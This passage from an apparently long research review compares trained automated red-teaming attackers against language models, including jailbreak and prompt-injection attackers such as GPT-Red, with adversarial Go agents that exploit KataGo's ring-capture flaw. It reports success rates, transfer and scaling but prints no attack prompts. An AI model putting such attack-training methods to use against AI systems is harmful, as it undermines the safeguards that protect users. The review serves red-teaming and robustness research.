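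Refusals probably mattered much less for the 14-billion-parameter attacker in the table. Its uncensored version scored 55 percent, slightly below the ordinary version's 60, while trained attackers of the same size scored 84.5 and 91. Unless the modification damaged the model in some other way, removing refusals did not help, and nearly all of the gain came from learning to attack. The table has no uncensored 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, so it is harder to tell how much of the smaller attacker's 47.5-point gain came from skill rather than fewer refusals.

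The trained attackers also had help from a strong model, GPT-4.1, which graded every attempt during training. Its grades may have taught a small model things it would not have learned alone. The attacker in Go had similar help, since it used its victim's own network to predict replies. In the final test, the language-model attackers no longer had the grader's help, but they could still read the target's replies.

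Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, got good results without a strong teacher. They first trained their attacker, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to imitate 397 example conversations in which a 7-billion-parameter model had written both sides. They then trained it by reinforcement learning against a target with only 1 billion parameters, using a small safety classifier to determine which attempts had worked.

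The researchers tested the attacker on 200 HarmBench goals that were not in its training data, with one conversation for each goal, lasting up to five turns. GPT-4o judged the replies, and only the highest possible harmfulness score counted as a success. The next table shows some of the 12 targets.

| Target | After imitation only | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 86% |
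| o3-mini | 22% | 86.5% |
| Grok-4 | 7.5% | 75% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.5% | 71% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 3% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 51% | 81.5% |

Across all 12 targets, the average rose by 44.5 points to 81.5 percent. The attacker had already learned to take part in attacks during the imitation stage, so the later gains can't have come mainly from it no longer refusing. A small model became effective against much more capable ones by practicing on a target far weaker than any of them.

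Differences between judges make it risky to compare these percentages across studies. When Feng and colleagues tested an attacker against GPT-oss-20B on HarmBench, its success rate was 15.1 percent under one automatic judge and 39 percent under another. The comparisons between trained and untrained attackers are safer because each comparison uses a single judge.

### Skill at the task or knowledge of one victim

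Bullwinkel and colleagues trained and tested their attackers against GPT-4.1, so the attackers might have learned only that model's weaknesses. That would make them victim specialists, like the Go attacker that beats KataGo but rarely beats other strong engines. To find out, the team tested the trained 14-billion-parameter attacker against three models it had not trained against, from Microsoft, Meta and Google. It succeeded on 82 to 93 percent of the goals, about as often as against GPT-4.1. Most of what it had learned therefore worked against other targets too, which makes it a specialist in the task rather than in one victim.

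The three new targets in this test have at most 9 billion parameters and may have been easy to attack, which weakens the evidence. Guo and colleagues' attacker is better evidence because it trained on a very weak target and then succeeded against strong ones. Feng and colleagues' attackers also did well against GPT-4.1, even though their main training setups used small Llama models as targets.

OpenAI's experience was different. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI built mainly for prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else. An attacker trained against a fixed defender became good mainly at beating that defender and did worse against others, though the paper gives no figures for this comparison. Such attackers were also more likely to settle on a narrow set of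 methods.

For the final version, OpenAI used a varied group of defenders that kept learning during training. An early run against nine fixed defenders had already shown that variety helped. Attacks that worked on one defender did not always work on the other eight, so the attacker had learned to look for the weaknesses of whichever model it faced.

It isn't clear why training against one fixed target produced broad skill in some studies and narrow skill at OpenAI. The studies differed in both the kind of attack and the defender. Ordinary chat models may share many weaknesses, so an attacker who learns to beat one can beat most of them. A model whose developers have already fixed the common weaknesses may have only unusual ones left. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

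GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, so comparing the two is also a clean test of attack training with general capability held constant. Wallace and colleagues gave both models the same tools and tested them on ten data-theft scenarios that were not part of GPT-Red's training. The two made similar progress on the easier scenarios. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. In a separate test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded more often than both GPT-5.5 and human testers.

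Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6, and in the same kind of test GPT-Red succeeded against that model less than 4 percent of the time. Most of the targets in the other studies are older and had no comparable training, so success rates of 80 or 90 percent against them are weak evidence of how vulnerable the best-defended models of late 2026 are.

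An attacker can also transfer well to new targets but poorly to new goals. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026), researchers at NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter attacker on a list of goals and kept other kinds for testing. Its success rate rose from 33.89 to 85 percent on the trained goals, but only from 20.87 to 29.35 percent on the unfamiliar kinds.

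Part of this difference may come from the scoring, since a language model judged the familiar goals and separate automatic detectors judged the others. The unfamiliar goals were also deliberately unlike ordinary harmful requests. Even so, the attacker gained 51 points on familiar goals and only 8 on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that much of its skill was specific to the goals it had practiced. The good results on HarmBench are weaker evidence that the skill generalizes, because HarmBench's goals resemble those in AdvBench.

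### Does the number of parameters matter?

Parameter count is only a rough guide to general capability, and a poor one across model families. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, compared eight models that had not been trained to attack, and the smallest was the best attacker. The attackers wrote questions about 500 short texts, and an attack succeeded if the target's answer was unfaithful to the text. The table groups the attackers by family, except for two that were each the only model tested from their family.

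| Family | Attacker | Success against Llama 3.1 8B | Success against Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | Mini | 10.27% | 13.00% |
| | MoE (larger) | 7.47% | 6.67% |
| Qwen2 | 7 billion parameters | 4.93% | 4.33% |
| | 72 billion parameters | 6.67% | 7.33% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion parameters | 2.47% | 1.67% |
| | 70 billion parameters | 4.20% | 2.93% |

The winner, Phi-3.5-mini, has about 4 billion parameters and beat models with more than 70 billion. But in the Qwen and Llama families, the larger model did better against both targets. Family made more difference than size. Because families differ in training data and methods as well as design, Alotaibi and colleagues treat the claim that design matters more than size as a hypothesis that needs a controlled test.

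The result also has limited bearing on harmful requests, because getting a model to misreport a text is a different task and the attackers never saw the target's answers, so they couldn't adapt. The automatic judges were also unreliable at spotting the rare failures. Compared with GPT-4o's verdicts, their majority vote scored only 0.325 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed failures and false alarms.

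When researchers train attackers of different sizes in the same way, the larger one usually wins. Guo and colleagues repeated a smaller version of their experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model instead of the 8-billion-parameter one, keeping all other settings the same.

| Target | 8 billion, imitation only | 3 billion, fully trained | 8 billion, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 59% | 77.5% |
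| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 51% | 61.5% | 71.5% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 58% | 73% | 86.5% |

When both attackers are fully trained, the larger one leads by 10 to 18.5 points. But the fully trained small attacker beats, by 10.5 to 15 points, a larger one whose training stopped after imitation. Training matters more than size here, as it did for Bullwinkel and colleagues.

Chance could account for part of these leads. When Guo and colleagues repeated their main training run five times, the standard deviation for the commercial targets they list ranged from about 3 to 11 points. The size comparison appears to use only one run per size, and the three targets aren't independent tests, because they all faced the same two attackers.

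Size had a smaller effect on the trained attackers in the two Qwen2.5 studies. It made no visible difference on AdvBench, which supplied their training goals. Bullwinkel and colleagues' two attackers both scored 90 percent in conversation, and those from Feng and colleagues scored 92.3 percent with 3 billion parameters and 92.5 percent with 14 billion. On HarmBench, the larger attackers led by 6.5 and 4 points. General capability may help an attacker apply what it learned to less familiar goals, but with 200 test goals, a 4-point lead is well within chance and a 6.5-point lead is borderline.

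Easy targets can hide differences between attackers. *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026) compares attackers with 32 and 14 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family. They scored 99 and 98 percent against one target and 96 and 95 percent against another, but against a third, more resistant target, the larger attacker scored 73 percent and the smaller one 57 percent.

Small attackers may also struggle with longer plans. Feng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter attacker to write all its messages in advance. It did best with a limit of seven messages and worse with a limit of ten, which they attribute to the model's limited capacity. But the 8-billion-parameter attacker from Guo and colleagues also got worse when its conversations grew from five turns to seven. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a reward that comes only at the end, a problem that a larger model might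 not solve.

### Fitting the two results together

Both sets of findings make sense if attack success depends on general capability and on training to attack. In the simplest version, training adds a term to the capability curve:

log-odds of success = k · gap + b + T

T is the benefit an attacker gets from training to attack. Panfilov and colleagues studied attackers with a T of zero, so the attackers differed mostly in general capability. A trained attacker that is less capable than its target, and so has a negative gap, can still succeed if T is large enough. The correlation they found would then be real but hold only among attackers with similar training.

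The results from Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that T is roughly 2. In conversation, training raised the log-odds of success by 2.2 for the smaller attacker and 1.9 for the larger. With a single message, the gains were 1.7 and 2.1. Training therefore multiplied the odds of success by about 6 to 9 for both models. Some of this gain may come from fewer refusals, especially for the smaller model.

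If the slope of 1.73 also applies to these attackers, a gain of 2 corresponds to about 1.16 units of capability gap. An untrained attacker that scored 50 percent on MMLU-Pro would have to reach about 76 percent to improve as much. The conversion is only illustrative, because the two studies used different procedures and numbers of attempts. Even the untrained 14-billion-parameter attacker did much better against GPT-4.1 than the median line predicts for an attacker that scores lower than its target.

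But a constant T can't be the whole explanation. For Guo and colleagues' attacker, reinforcement learning raised the log-odds by about 1.4 against the 8-billion-parameter Llama target, 2.0 against GPT-4o and 5.1 against Claude 4 Sonnet. Training helped most where the attacker had been doing worst. Training may have taught it to get past defenses that stop an untrained attacker completely. If so, the target's general capability would matter less against a trained attacker.

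How much training helps attackers of different general capability is just as uncertain. It might help every model equally, as the Qwen2.5 figures suggest, and the trained line in the capability curve would then run parallel to the untrained one. If training makes up for a lack of general capability, small models would gain more and the trained line would be flatter. If training instead depends on general capability, large models would gain more and the line would be steeper.

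To separate the effect of general capability from that of training to attack, researchers could take one family of models, ranging from under 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and first remove refusals from all of them. They would then give models of each size different amounts of attack training, including none, and test them on targets and goals not used in training. Some targets would have to be resistant enough to keep the best attackers' success rates well below 100 percent. Each combination of size and amount of training would need several training runs because results vary so much between runs.

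An equal budget can mean that every attacker gets the same number of practice conversations or the same amount of computing. Larger models use more computing per word, so they use more in total under the first definition and practice less under the second. An 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly two and a half times as much computing per word as a 3-billion-parameter one, so Guo and colleagues' comparison, which used identical settings for both, gave the larger attacker more computing. The experiment should use both definitions, because a small model might catch up with the extra practice that equal computing allows.

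No published study seems to have done all of this. Guo and colleagues compared two model sizes, and Feng and colleagues trained models from 3 to 14 billion parameters, a range too narrow to show the shape of a curve.

Researchers would also need to measure each attacker's general capability before and after training. The Go attackers are narrow specialists because they play badly against almost everyone but their victim. None of the success rates above is evidence that learning to attack made a language model worse at anything else. OpenAI mixed ordinary tasks into GPT-Red's training to preserve its other abilities. Despite their specialized training, the language-model attackers may still be as good at everything else as the models they started from.

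## Is specialization the cause? The argument and its rivals

Specialization seems the most obvious explanation for the cyclic-adversary's wins, because it trained to beat a single engine and plays like a beginner against people. But the wins could instead come from its million practice games, its constant use of KataGo's network during training, or a serious flaw in its opponent.

Specialization is the cause if an attacker that was alike in every other way, but had not prepared for this victim, would have lost. The argument that it is the cause has four premises:

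1. The attacker is weak at the game in general.
2. Players of that strength who have not specialized lose to the victim.
3. Training against the victim turns the attacker's losses into wins.
4. Nothing else explains the wins.

The last premise is the hardest to establish, because training against a victim changes several things at once.

### Is the attacker weak in general?

The cyclic-adversary ranked around 17 kyu in games against the public, which is good evidence that it is weak. The later attackers also play badly at the start of their games. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the research team's website, describes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent by move 24, long before the attacker had set its trap.

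Go is a better test of the argument than language models are. The argument's premise has much less support for language models, because there is no evidence that learning to attack made them worse at other tasks.

### Do unspecialized players of that strength lose?

GNU Go, an older program, ranks at 10 or 11 kyu on the KGS server, so it is a better all-round player than the attacker. Wang and colleagues collected ratings that put a copy of AlphaZero 2,099 Elo points above GNU Go, which implies that GNU Go would win about one game in 177,000. KataGo at 4,096 visits is probably stronger than that copy of AlphaZero. Elo predictions are unreliable over such large gaps, but ordinary weak players clearly have almost no chance against programs this strong.

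Wang and colleagues also tested four simple scripts that have no skill but were inspired by how their trained attackers play. *Edge* plays at random in the outermost ring of the board that still has room, and *Spiral* fills the same points in a fixed counterclockwise order. *Random* plays any legal move. *Mirror* copies the opponent's last move, reflected across a diagonal. If KataGo passes and a script would win by ending the game there, the script passes too.

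| Victim | Without search | With 4 or more visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 network | Edge wins 45% of its games as White | No script works well |
| The same network, patched | Mirror wins very occasionally | No script works well |
| KataGo, a quarter of the way through its development | Edge and Random win every game | Much harder to beat |
| The same network, patched | Only Mirror wins any games | Only Mirror wins any games |

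When the scripts win, it is usually because of *komi*, the 6.5 points that White gets for moving second. They almost never win as Black. KataGo probably passes while the script's stray stones still keep KataGo's territory from counting, which leaves the score close enough for komi to decide the game. The patch, which forbids early passing, stops nearly all of these wins.

So the premise is not always true. A script that plays at random has no knowledge of KataGo or of Go strategy, yet it won every game against one KataGo network. Specialization therefore explains less of the pass-adversary's success against KataGo without search than it seems to. Training still helped a lot, since the pass-adversary won nearly every game against the 2022 network as either color, often by more than 50 points.

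The premise does hold for the cyclic-adversary's victims. The cyclic-adversary beats KataGo with the patch on and with thousands of visits per move, and no script does well under either condition.

A win against a victim also doesn't show that the winner is a specialist. When Tseng and colleagues matched the ordinary 2022 network against their hardened one, the ordinary network won 66 percent of the games. The attacker from the ninth round won 59 percent against the same hardened network at the same 4,096 visits.

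The two winners had nearly the same win rate but won in very different ways. The ordinary network played better Go, an advantage of about 107 Elo points, while the attacker captured rings of stones. Their win rates alone therefore don't show which of them had specialized.

### Does training against the victim turn losses into wins?

The best evidence comes from attackers that lost to a victim, trained against it, and then won. The network size and the attacker's search stay the same in these comparisons, so the difference comes from the further training.

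| Victim | Original cyclic-adversary | After further training | Further training, GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0 of 400 games, victim at 1,600 visits | 188 of 400 (47%), victim at 4,096 visits | 1,155 |
| Transformer-based engine | 2.5%, victim at 512 visits | 78%, victim at 65,536 visits | 409 |

Both rows understate the improvement, because the victim searched more in the second test than in the first.

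The largest change that Tseng and colleagues report is from 0 to 92 percent, against a KataGo network that had practiced on ring positions. The attacker's further training took 8 percent of the computing that went into the defense. These figures seem to describe the attack on the May 2024 network. The attacker had 1,448 GPU-days of training beyond the original cyclic-adversary, and KataGo had 18,412 GPU-days of training after its developers began adding ring positions:

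1,448 / 18,412 = 7.9%

The 92 percent probably refers to a victim with relatively little search, since the same attacker won 75 percent at 4,096 visits.

The 8 percent figure understates how much computing the attack took relative to the defense. At most a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games in that period started from special positions of this kind. The rest was ordinary training that would have happened anyway. If 0.3 percent of the computing counts as defense, the defense took about 55 GPU-days and the attack took 26 times as much. The change in the win rate is good evidence that training against the victim works, but the 8 percent figure is weak evidence about whether attacking takes less computing than defending.

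Retraining the attacker against the May 2023 network lowered its win rate against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits from 97.3 to 55.8 percent. The attacker had adjusted to the new victim at the expense of the old one. If further training had simply made it a better Go player, it should have kept beating the 2022 network.

This loss is not inevitable. In the nine-round experiment, attackers generally kept beating the earlier versions of the victim, perhaps because those versions differed less from each other than KataGo's 2022 and 2023 networks did.

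Training against the victim doesn't always succeed with a reasonable amount of compute. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly when the victim used 16 or more visits, and the round-five attacker had trained for 862 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues suspect that these attackers got stuck refining a weak attack, because the ninth attacker later beat the same victims.

A separate team got similar results with another engine. According to Wang and colleagues, Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero and used the victim's own network to predict its moves. The attacker won 90 percent of games when AlphaZero did not search and 65 percent when it searched with 800 visits. Training against a fixed victim therefore works on more than one program, but these results don't show which part of that training matters.

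### Access to the victim's network

Any player could win more often if it knew what its opponent would do next. The attackers have this advantage because they run the victim's network during their own search.

Better predictions of KataGo's moves do help the attacker. In one set of test games, an earlier version of the cyclic adversary won every time when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but did worse when it assumed KataGo would play straight from its network without searching. A more exact simulation also corrected the finished attacker's mistakes in five test positions.

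But accurate predictions are not enough if the victim no longer makes the mistake the attack exploits. Even with an exact simulation of the victim, the pass-adversary's win rate fell from 88 percent when KataGo used 8 visits to 8 percent when it used 16.

Tseng and colleagues also report a run in which the usual access to the victim did not quickly turn a strong all-round player into a successful attacker. The attacker started as a copy of the 2022 KataGo network, which gave it far more general skill than usual, and trained against that same network. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, and it never learned to beat its victim. It might have improved with more training, but other runs had shown clear progress by that point.

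The cyclic-adversary also won a few games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without useful access to either, since its search was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than theirs. Human players have won with the ring trick too, without running any engine's network during the game.

Access therefore explains part of the high win rate against KataGo, but the trick can work without it.

During training, the role of access to KataGo's network is harder to separate from specialization, because the attacker used the network's predictions there as well. An attacker could in principle learn to predict KataGo's moves from its games alone, but Wang and colleagues expected this to take a very large number of games, since a similar attack in a simpler setting had needed tens of millions of time steps. If such an attack succeeded, it would show that a specialist can learn to beat its victim without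 running the victim's network.

### The number of tries

With enough tries, even a poor attacker may succeed by luck. This matters a great deal in some of the language-model tests. Panfilov and colleagues, for example, required only one success in up to 25 attempts. If an attacker succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is

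1 − (1 − p)^25

For p = 5 percent this comes to 72 percent, so an attacker that fails 19 times out of 20 could still achieve most of its goals. Real attempts are not independent, because the attacker learns from earlier replies and some goals are harder than others, but allowing more attempts clearly raises the scores.

It doesn't explain why some attackers do better than others under the same limit, or why the attacker trained by Guo and colleagues usually succeeded with a single conversation per goal.

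The cyclic-adversary wins nearly all of its test games in Go, and each game counts once, so the results don't depend on repeated tries at the test stage. It made its many tries earlier, in about a million training games.

The attacker needed those games, but their number can't be the main reason it succeeded, because KataGo had played 56 times as many against itself without removing the flaw. In self-play, both sides wrongly rate the ring as safe, so neither tends to surround it. The capture therefore rarely happens, and the network has few examples to learn from. The attacker's games were more useful because they rewarded any plan that beat KataGo, including plans that KataGo would rate poorly.

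### One flaw is enough

An attacker needs to find only one weakness in the victim, whereas the victim has to play soundly in every position the attacker can reach. This asymmetry is especially strong in Go, where the size of a win doesn't matter, so the attacker can give up most of the board as long as it captures the ring.

The scores show how much the attacker gives up. *Positional adversarial training* lists ten randomly chosen games between a retrained attacker and KataGo's December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The attacker won three, by 115.5 to 133.5 points, and lost seven, by 183.5 to 281.5. An all-round player that lost this heavily would look hopeless, but a heavy loss is no worse for the attacker than a narrow one.

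The nine-round experiment tested the asymmetry more directly. Each hardened version quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of its games against the latest attacker when it used 256 visits, and it kept its defenses against earlier attackers. But at 4,096 visits, the final version lost most of its games to a newly trained attacker that used another variation of the ring. Tseng and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can adapt has the advantage.

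*Beyond the Board*, an article from FAR AI, reports that the attackers needed more training compute against defended engines than against the original KataGo. Wang and colleagues made a rough guess, based on the trend in their training run, that reaching a 90 percent win rate against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits might take 10,000 GPU-days. That is about eight times what the original attack needed to do as well against the undefended network.

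The asymmetry explains how a weak player can beat a strong one at all. If the attacker had to outplay KataGo everywhere, specialized training would help little. But every opponent of KataGo has the same advantage, including the professionals and hobbyists who played it for three years without finding the trick, so the asymmetry can't explain why this attacker found a flaw and they did not. It is better seen as a condition that makes specialization useful than as a rival explanation.

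### The victim's own defect

The strongest rival explanation is that KataGo has a defect and the attacker just happens to be the player who exploits it. Researchers can look for such a defect without using an attacker.

Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and broke the ring with the smallest change possible, such as swapping the color of one stone. In their examples, the same groups were still alive or dead and the best next moves were the same, yet many versions of KataGo judged the two positions very differently.

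The team then compared the network's activity on the two positions. It was fairly similar up to the 25th layer. The 26th layer has 256 channels, each holding one value for every point on the board, and a few of them differed strongly across the whole board. A later KataGo network that had trained on ring positions differed from the 2022 network in the same channels. These channels respond to the ring itself, though the error may begin elsewhere.

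Wu has suggested another possible cause of the error besides misapplied rules of thumb. The network passes information from stone to stone along a group. In a ring, the information can travel all the way around, and the network may be unable to detect that it has returned to its starting point. It would then count the same liberties several times and greatly overestimate the group's safety.

KataGo has other weaknesses that appear without a hostile opponent. Wang and colleagues built a position in which Black can always win with the simple strategy of connecting any two of its groups that White threatens to separate. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40 percent of the time. The team suspects that the strategy is hard for KataGo because Black has to follow it for many moves without a mistake.

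### The transformer experiment

The ring trick also works on several other strong engines, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. The team's page *Vision transformer* notes that all of them use convolutional networks. A convolutional layer mostly combines information from neighboring points, so information needs many layers to cross the board. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on large groups.

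Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by building a Go engine around a vision transformer, a network that divides the board into small patches and lets each patch draw directly on information from every other patch. They trained it only on self-play games, because it might otherwise have learned the flaw by imitating games played by convolutional engines.

The new engine was still vulnerable to the trick, which it should have resisted if convolution were the cause. The original cyclic-adversary, which had never trained against the new engine, won a few games, although a novice should almost never beat an engine this strong. The retrained attacker won most of its games. It still won by capturing rings, but the groups inside them were smaller and the boards were much more crowded.

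As a control, the team also trained a small convolutional engine with the same settings. The attacker that had been retrained against the transformer often beat this engine too, so the weakness it exploited was not unique to transformers. At equal playing strength, the transformer was slightly less vulnerable to the original attacker than the control was.

One objection is that the transformer had only 16 layers, which may be too few to follow a ring around the board. If so, the problem should shrink on smaller boards, where rings can be shorter. But the retrained attacker also won on 13-by-13 boards, and the engine misjudged a ring that the team built by hand on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, yet at 512 visits the engine gave White an average 79.9 percent chance of winning. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, the figure fell to 1.7 percent. With 2,048 visits, the engine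 judged the original position correctly.

Tseng and colleagues show that an engine can have the flaw without a convolutional network, which leaves the training method as a likely cause. All these engines learned by methods like AlphaZero's, in which a program trains mainly against opponents that play as it does. But Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better, and the flaw could also come from something more general about how neural networks learn.

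Self-play explains why an engine sees few captured rings, but a shortage of examples can't fully explain its losses. In the nine-round experiment, 18 percent of the victim's training games were against attackers that built rings, and it still lost to new variations. It learned to handle the rings it had seen without learning the general rule, whereas a human beginner who understands one of these attacks can defend against nearly all of them.

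Training an engine against a varied population of opponents would help separate these explanations, and Tseng and colleagues suggest several ways to do this in future work. If that engine still lost to ring attacks, self-play would be a less likely cause.

### Finding, using and causing the flaw

"The attacker wins because it is specialized" can mean that specialization is how somebody found the flaw, how a player uses it, or why it exists. The evidence best supports the first meaning, partly supports the second, and counts against the third.

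KataGo had the ring weakness before the cyclic-adversary trained against it, and the transformer engine developed the same weakness through self-play alone, so the attacker's specialized training could not have caused it. The weakness introduced by the patch against early passing is a partial exception, though there too the attacker found a flaw that the defenders had created.

Specialized training was very effective at finding the ring trick. Wang and colleagues did not know about the weakness until their attacker had learned to use it, and nobody knew that an opponent could consistently produce ring-shaped groups. Through training, the attacker learned to get from an empty board to a position that KataGo misjudges, even though KataGo was trying to win.

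A broader search might also have found the weakness. Nobody has given an all-round player the same computing budget and the task of finding weaknesses in many engines at once, so the evidence does not show that training against a single victim was necessary. It clearly wasn't necessary for the passing flaw, which a random script exposed in one network.

The weakness a specialist finds also depends on where its training starts. The attacker that exploited the flawed patch began as an early KataGo network instead of a random one. Tseng and colleagues started another attacker from a version of the cyclic-adversary that had not yet settled on ring attacks, and it found the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Attackers that started from a finished ring attack found more ring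 attacks. Specialized training is therefore a good way to find a weakness, but it doesn't necessarily find the most serious one or show how many there are.

The gift attack also shows that exploiting a flaw is a separate problem from finding it. The attacker that discovered the gift attack won most of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but none against the 2022 network or the transformer, even when they used only 4 visits. Yet Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the gift positions. The attacker probably could not steer them into those positions. Exploiting this flaw seems to require detailed preparation for a particular victim.

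Ring attacks depend less on such preparation. The attacker from the ninth round had trained against Tseng and colleagues' hardened network and never against KataGo's December 2023 network, but it beat the December 2023 network in 66 percent of games at 256 visits and 36 percent at 4,096. An attacker trained against the December 2023 network, however, won only 5 percent of its games against the hardened one. That attacker built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, which may have worked only on the network it had trained against.

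Specialization raises the win rate against a chosen victim, sometimes from near zero, but a player doesn't always need to specialize to exploit a flaw that someone else has found. A Go expert on the team learned the ring trick from the attacker's games and beat several engines with it, while remaining strong against other opponents.

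## How much general skill a specialist still needs

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team, was the Go expert who learned the ring trick from the attacker's games. In ordinary play Pelrine is weaker than KataGo but far stronger than the attacker. American Go E-Journal's *Pelrine Tops Denver Tourney* (2015) lists Pelrine as 6 dan, and in 2023 the Financial Times placed Pelrine one level below the top amateur ranking. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 forum post about the attack, compares this rank to international master in chess.

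### An amateur against superhuman engines

Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games (93 percent) against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot that someone outside the team ran on the KGS server. It was the strongest bot on KGS at the time. Pelrine had no computer help during the games. With only 15 games, the true win rate could be as low as 68 percent.

Pelrine then gave the bot head starts of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. Nine is the largest handicap in normal use. Wang and colleagues estimate that a human professional with nine extra stones would beat any opponent, human or AI, virtually every time. By rank, a 6-dan player would normally receive about three stones from a 9-dan bot, so by giving nine, Pelrine played about twelve stones away from a fair game. This figure is rough because American and KGS ranks differ and the KGS scale stops at 9 dan.

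The nine-stone game also shows that the trick can work even when the setup is far from perfect. The bot's extra stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start, which made the trick harder to set up. At move 141, Pelrine's outer stones enclosed the ring but left several gaps, and the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured key stones. It did neither, lost the group and resigned.

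Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. The trained attacker rarely beat Leela Zero, perhaps partly because it kept predicting KataGo's moves instead of Leela Zero's. A person can adjust to whatever the opponent plays, so general skill may help an attack work against other systems. But Wang and colleagues give no win rate for Pelrine's games at 100,000 visits, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

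### What the player has to do

In Pelrine's method, the player builds an inner group, surrounds the ring that the engine forms around it, makes the capture certain before the engine defends, and holds enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* advises giving the inner group barely enough space to live. Judging how much space is enough takes ordinary knowledge of which groups survive. In the game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36.

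Surrounding the ring also takes ordinary skill, since the outer stones must stop it from breaking out or joining another group. This would normally be very hard against a 9-dan opponent, but it is easier here because KataGo rates the ring as safe and often plays elsewhere. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122.

The capture depends most on special knowledge. Counting liberties is a basic skill, but by that count the attacker may seem unable to win the race, and the forum post recommends starting the race anyway. The player also has to hide the threat from KataGo's search by making the ring impossible to save long before capturing it. One way is to give the surrounding groups many liberties, so that the engine can't rescue the ring at the last moment by capturing one of them. In one game against JBXKata005, the ring was impossible to save by move 189 but stayed on the board until about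 move 237.

Wu made a similar point in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023), a Go forum discussion. Wu wrote that a newer network had improved mostly in positions close to the capture, so a player who made the capture inevitable much earlier could probably still beat the network.

The attacker needs ordinary Go skill throughout the game to hold the rest of the board, but much less than it takes to outplay KataGo. This is because the attacker can be well behind before the capture and still win. Pelrine called the method "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, according to Mezha.Media, citing the Financial Times.

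### Copying the later attacks

Pelrine also studied the attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained against newer engines, and reproduced several of their attacks without AI help during the games.

| Attack | Pelrine's victim | Victim's visits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift attack | KataGo, December 2023 | 1 | Won |
| Gift attack | KataGo, December 2023 | 256 and 512 | Several attempts, all lost |
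| Continuous-adversary's ring | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Won after more than 20 attempts |
| Big-adversary's ring | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |
| Ring attack | Transformer-based engine | 65,536 | Won; the easiest of the four attacks |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, which can revive one of the attacker's dead groups. *Positional adversarial training* describes how Pelrine prepared three places for the gift. Pelrine declined the first offer because KataGo was threatening to capture four stones elsewhere, then accepted two later ones, and KataGo resigned soon afterward. Pelrine needed general skill to keep the score close, because in some earlier attempts KataGo made the gift but was so far ahead that it won anyway.

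General skill was not enough once KataGo used search. Pelrine could still reach the right positions, but KataGo no longer offered the stones. Tseng and colleagues think the attack then depends on a delicate balance across the whole board. KataGo plays elsewhere if there are valuable moves there, but if there are none, it spends more of its search near the gift and finds the danger. The trained attacker managed this balance at 512 visits, though its win rate fell sharply beyond about 1,000 visits.

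The continuous-adversary's attack was hard for a different reason. Pelrine copied the unusual shape that this attacker builds inside the ring, but KataGo kept escaping. The attack finally worked when Pelrine added a move that threatened to cut off valuable stones attached to the ring and also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo gave up those stones. It could still have saved the ring and kept a considerable lead, but it played elsewhere. KataGo also chose the wrong move at the critical point when it had 4,096 visits.

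The trained attacker doesn't seem to use double threats like this. Pelrine may have missed some subtle part of its method and made up for it with an ordinary Go tactic. So general skill could replace some of the specialist's training when the attack depended on shapes and liberties, but not when it depended on steering KataGo's search precisely.

### How weak can the player be?

The weakest human reported to have succeeded was ranked 5 kyu on the Online Go Server in late 2022. On a single scale, that is ten ranks below Pelrine and twelve above the attacker's 17 kyu. The evidence is thin, because *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentions the success second-hand and does not report how much search KataGo used or how often the player had failed before.

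Wang and colleagues report that other people have also beaten several engines with the ring attack, but they don't give these players' ranks. According to the forum post, however, its readers probably can't do it themselves, and the recipe is reliable only for people with good basic Go skills.

The trained attacker wins with less general skill than any of these people, but it practiced the trick in about a million games and uses KataGo's network to predict replies. A human novice has neither advantage, so they need more general skill than the program to work out in each new position whether a group lives or who captures first.

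No published study seems to have measured this tradeoff. Researchers could teach the attack to players from 15 kyu to 6 dan and have each of them play the same engine many times at a fixed number of visits. Counting losses as well as wins would show the rank at which the attack starts to work.

### Finding the trick and carrying it out

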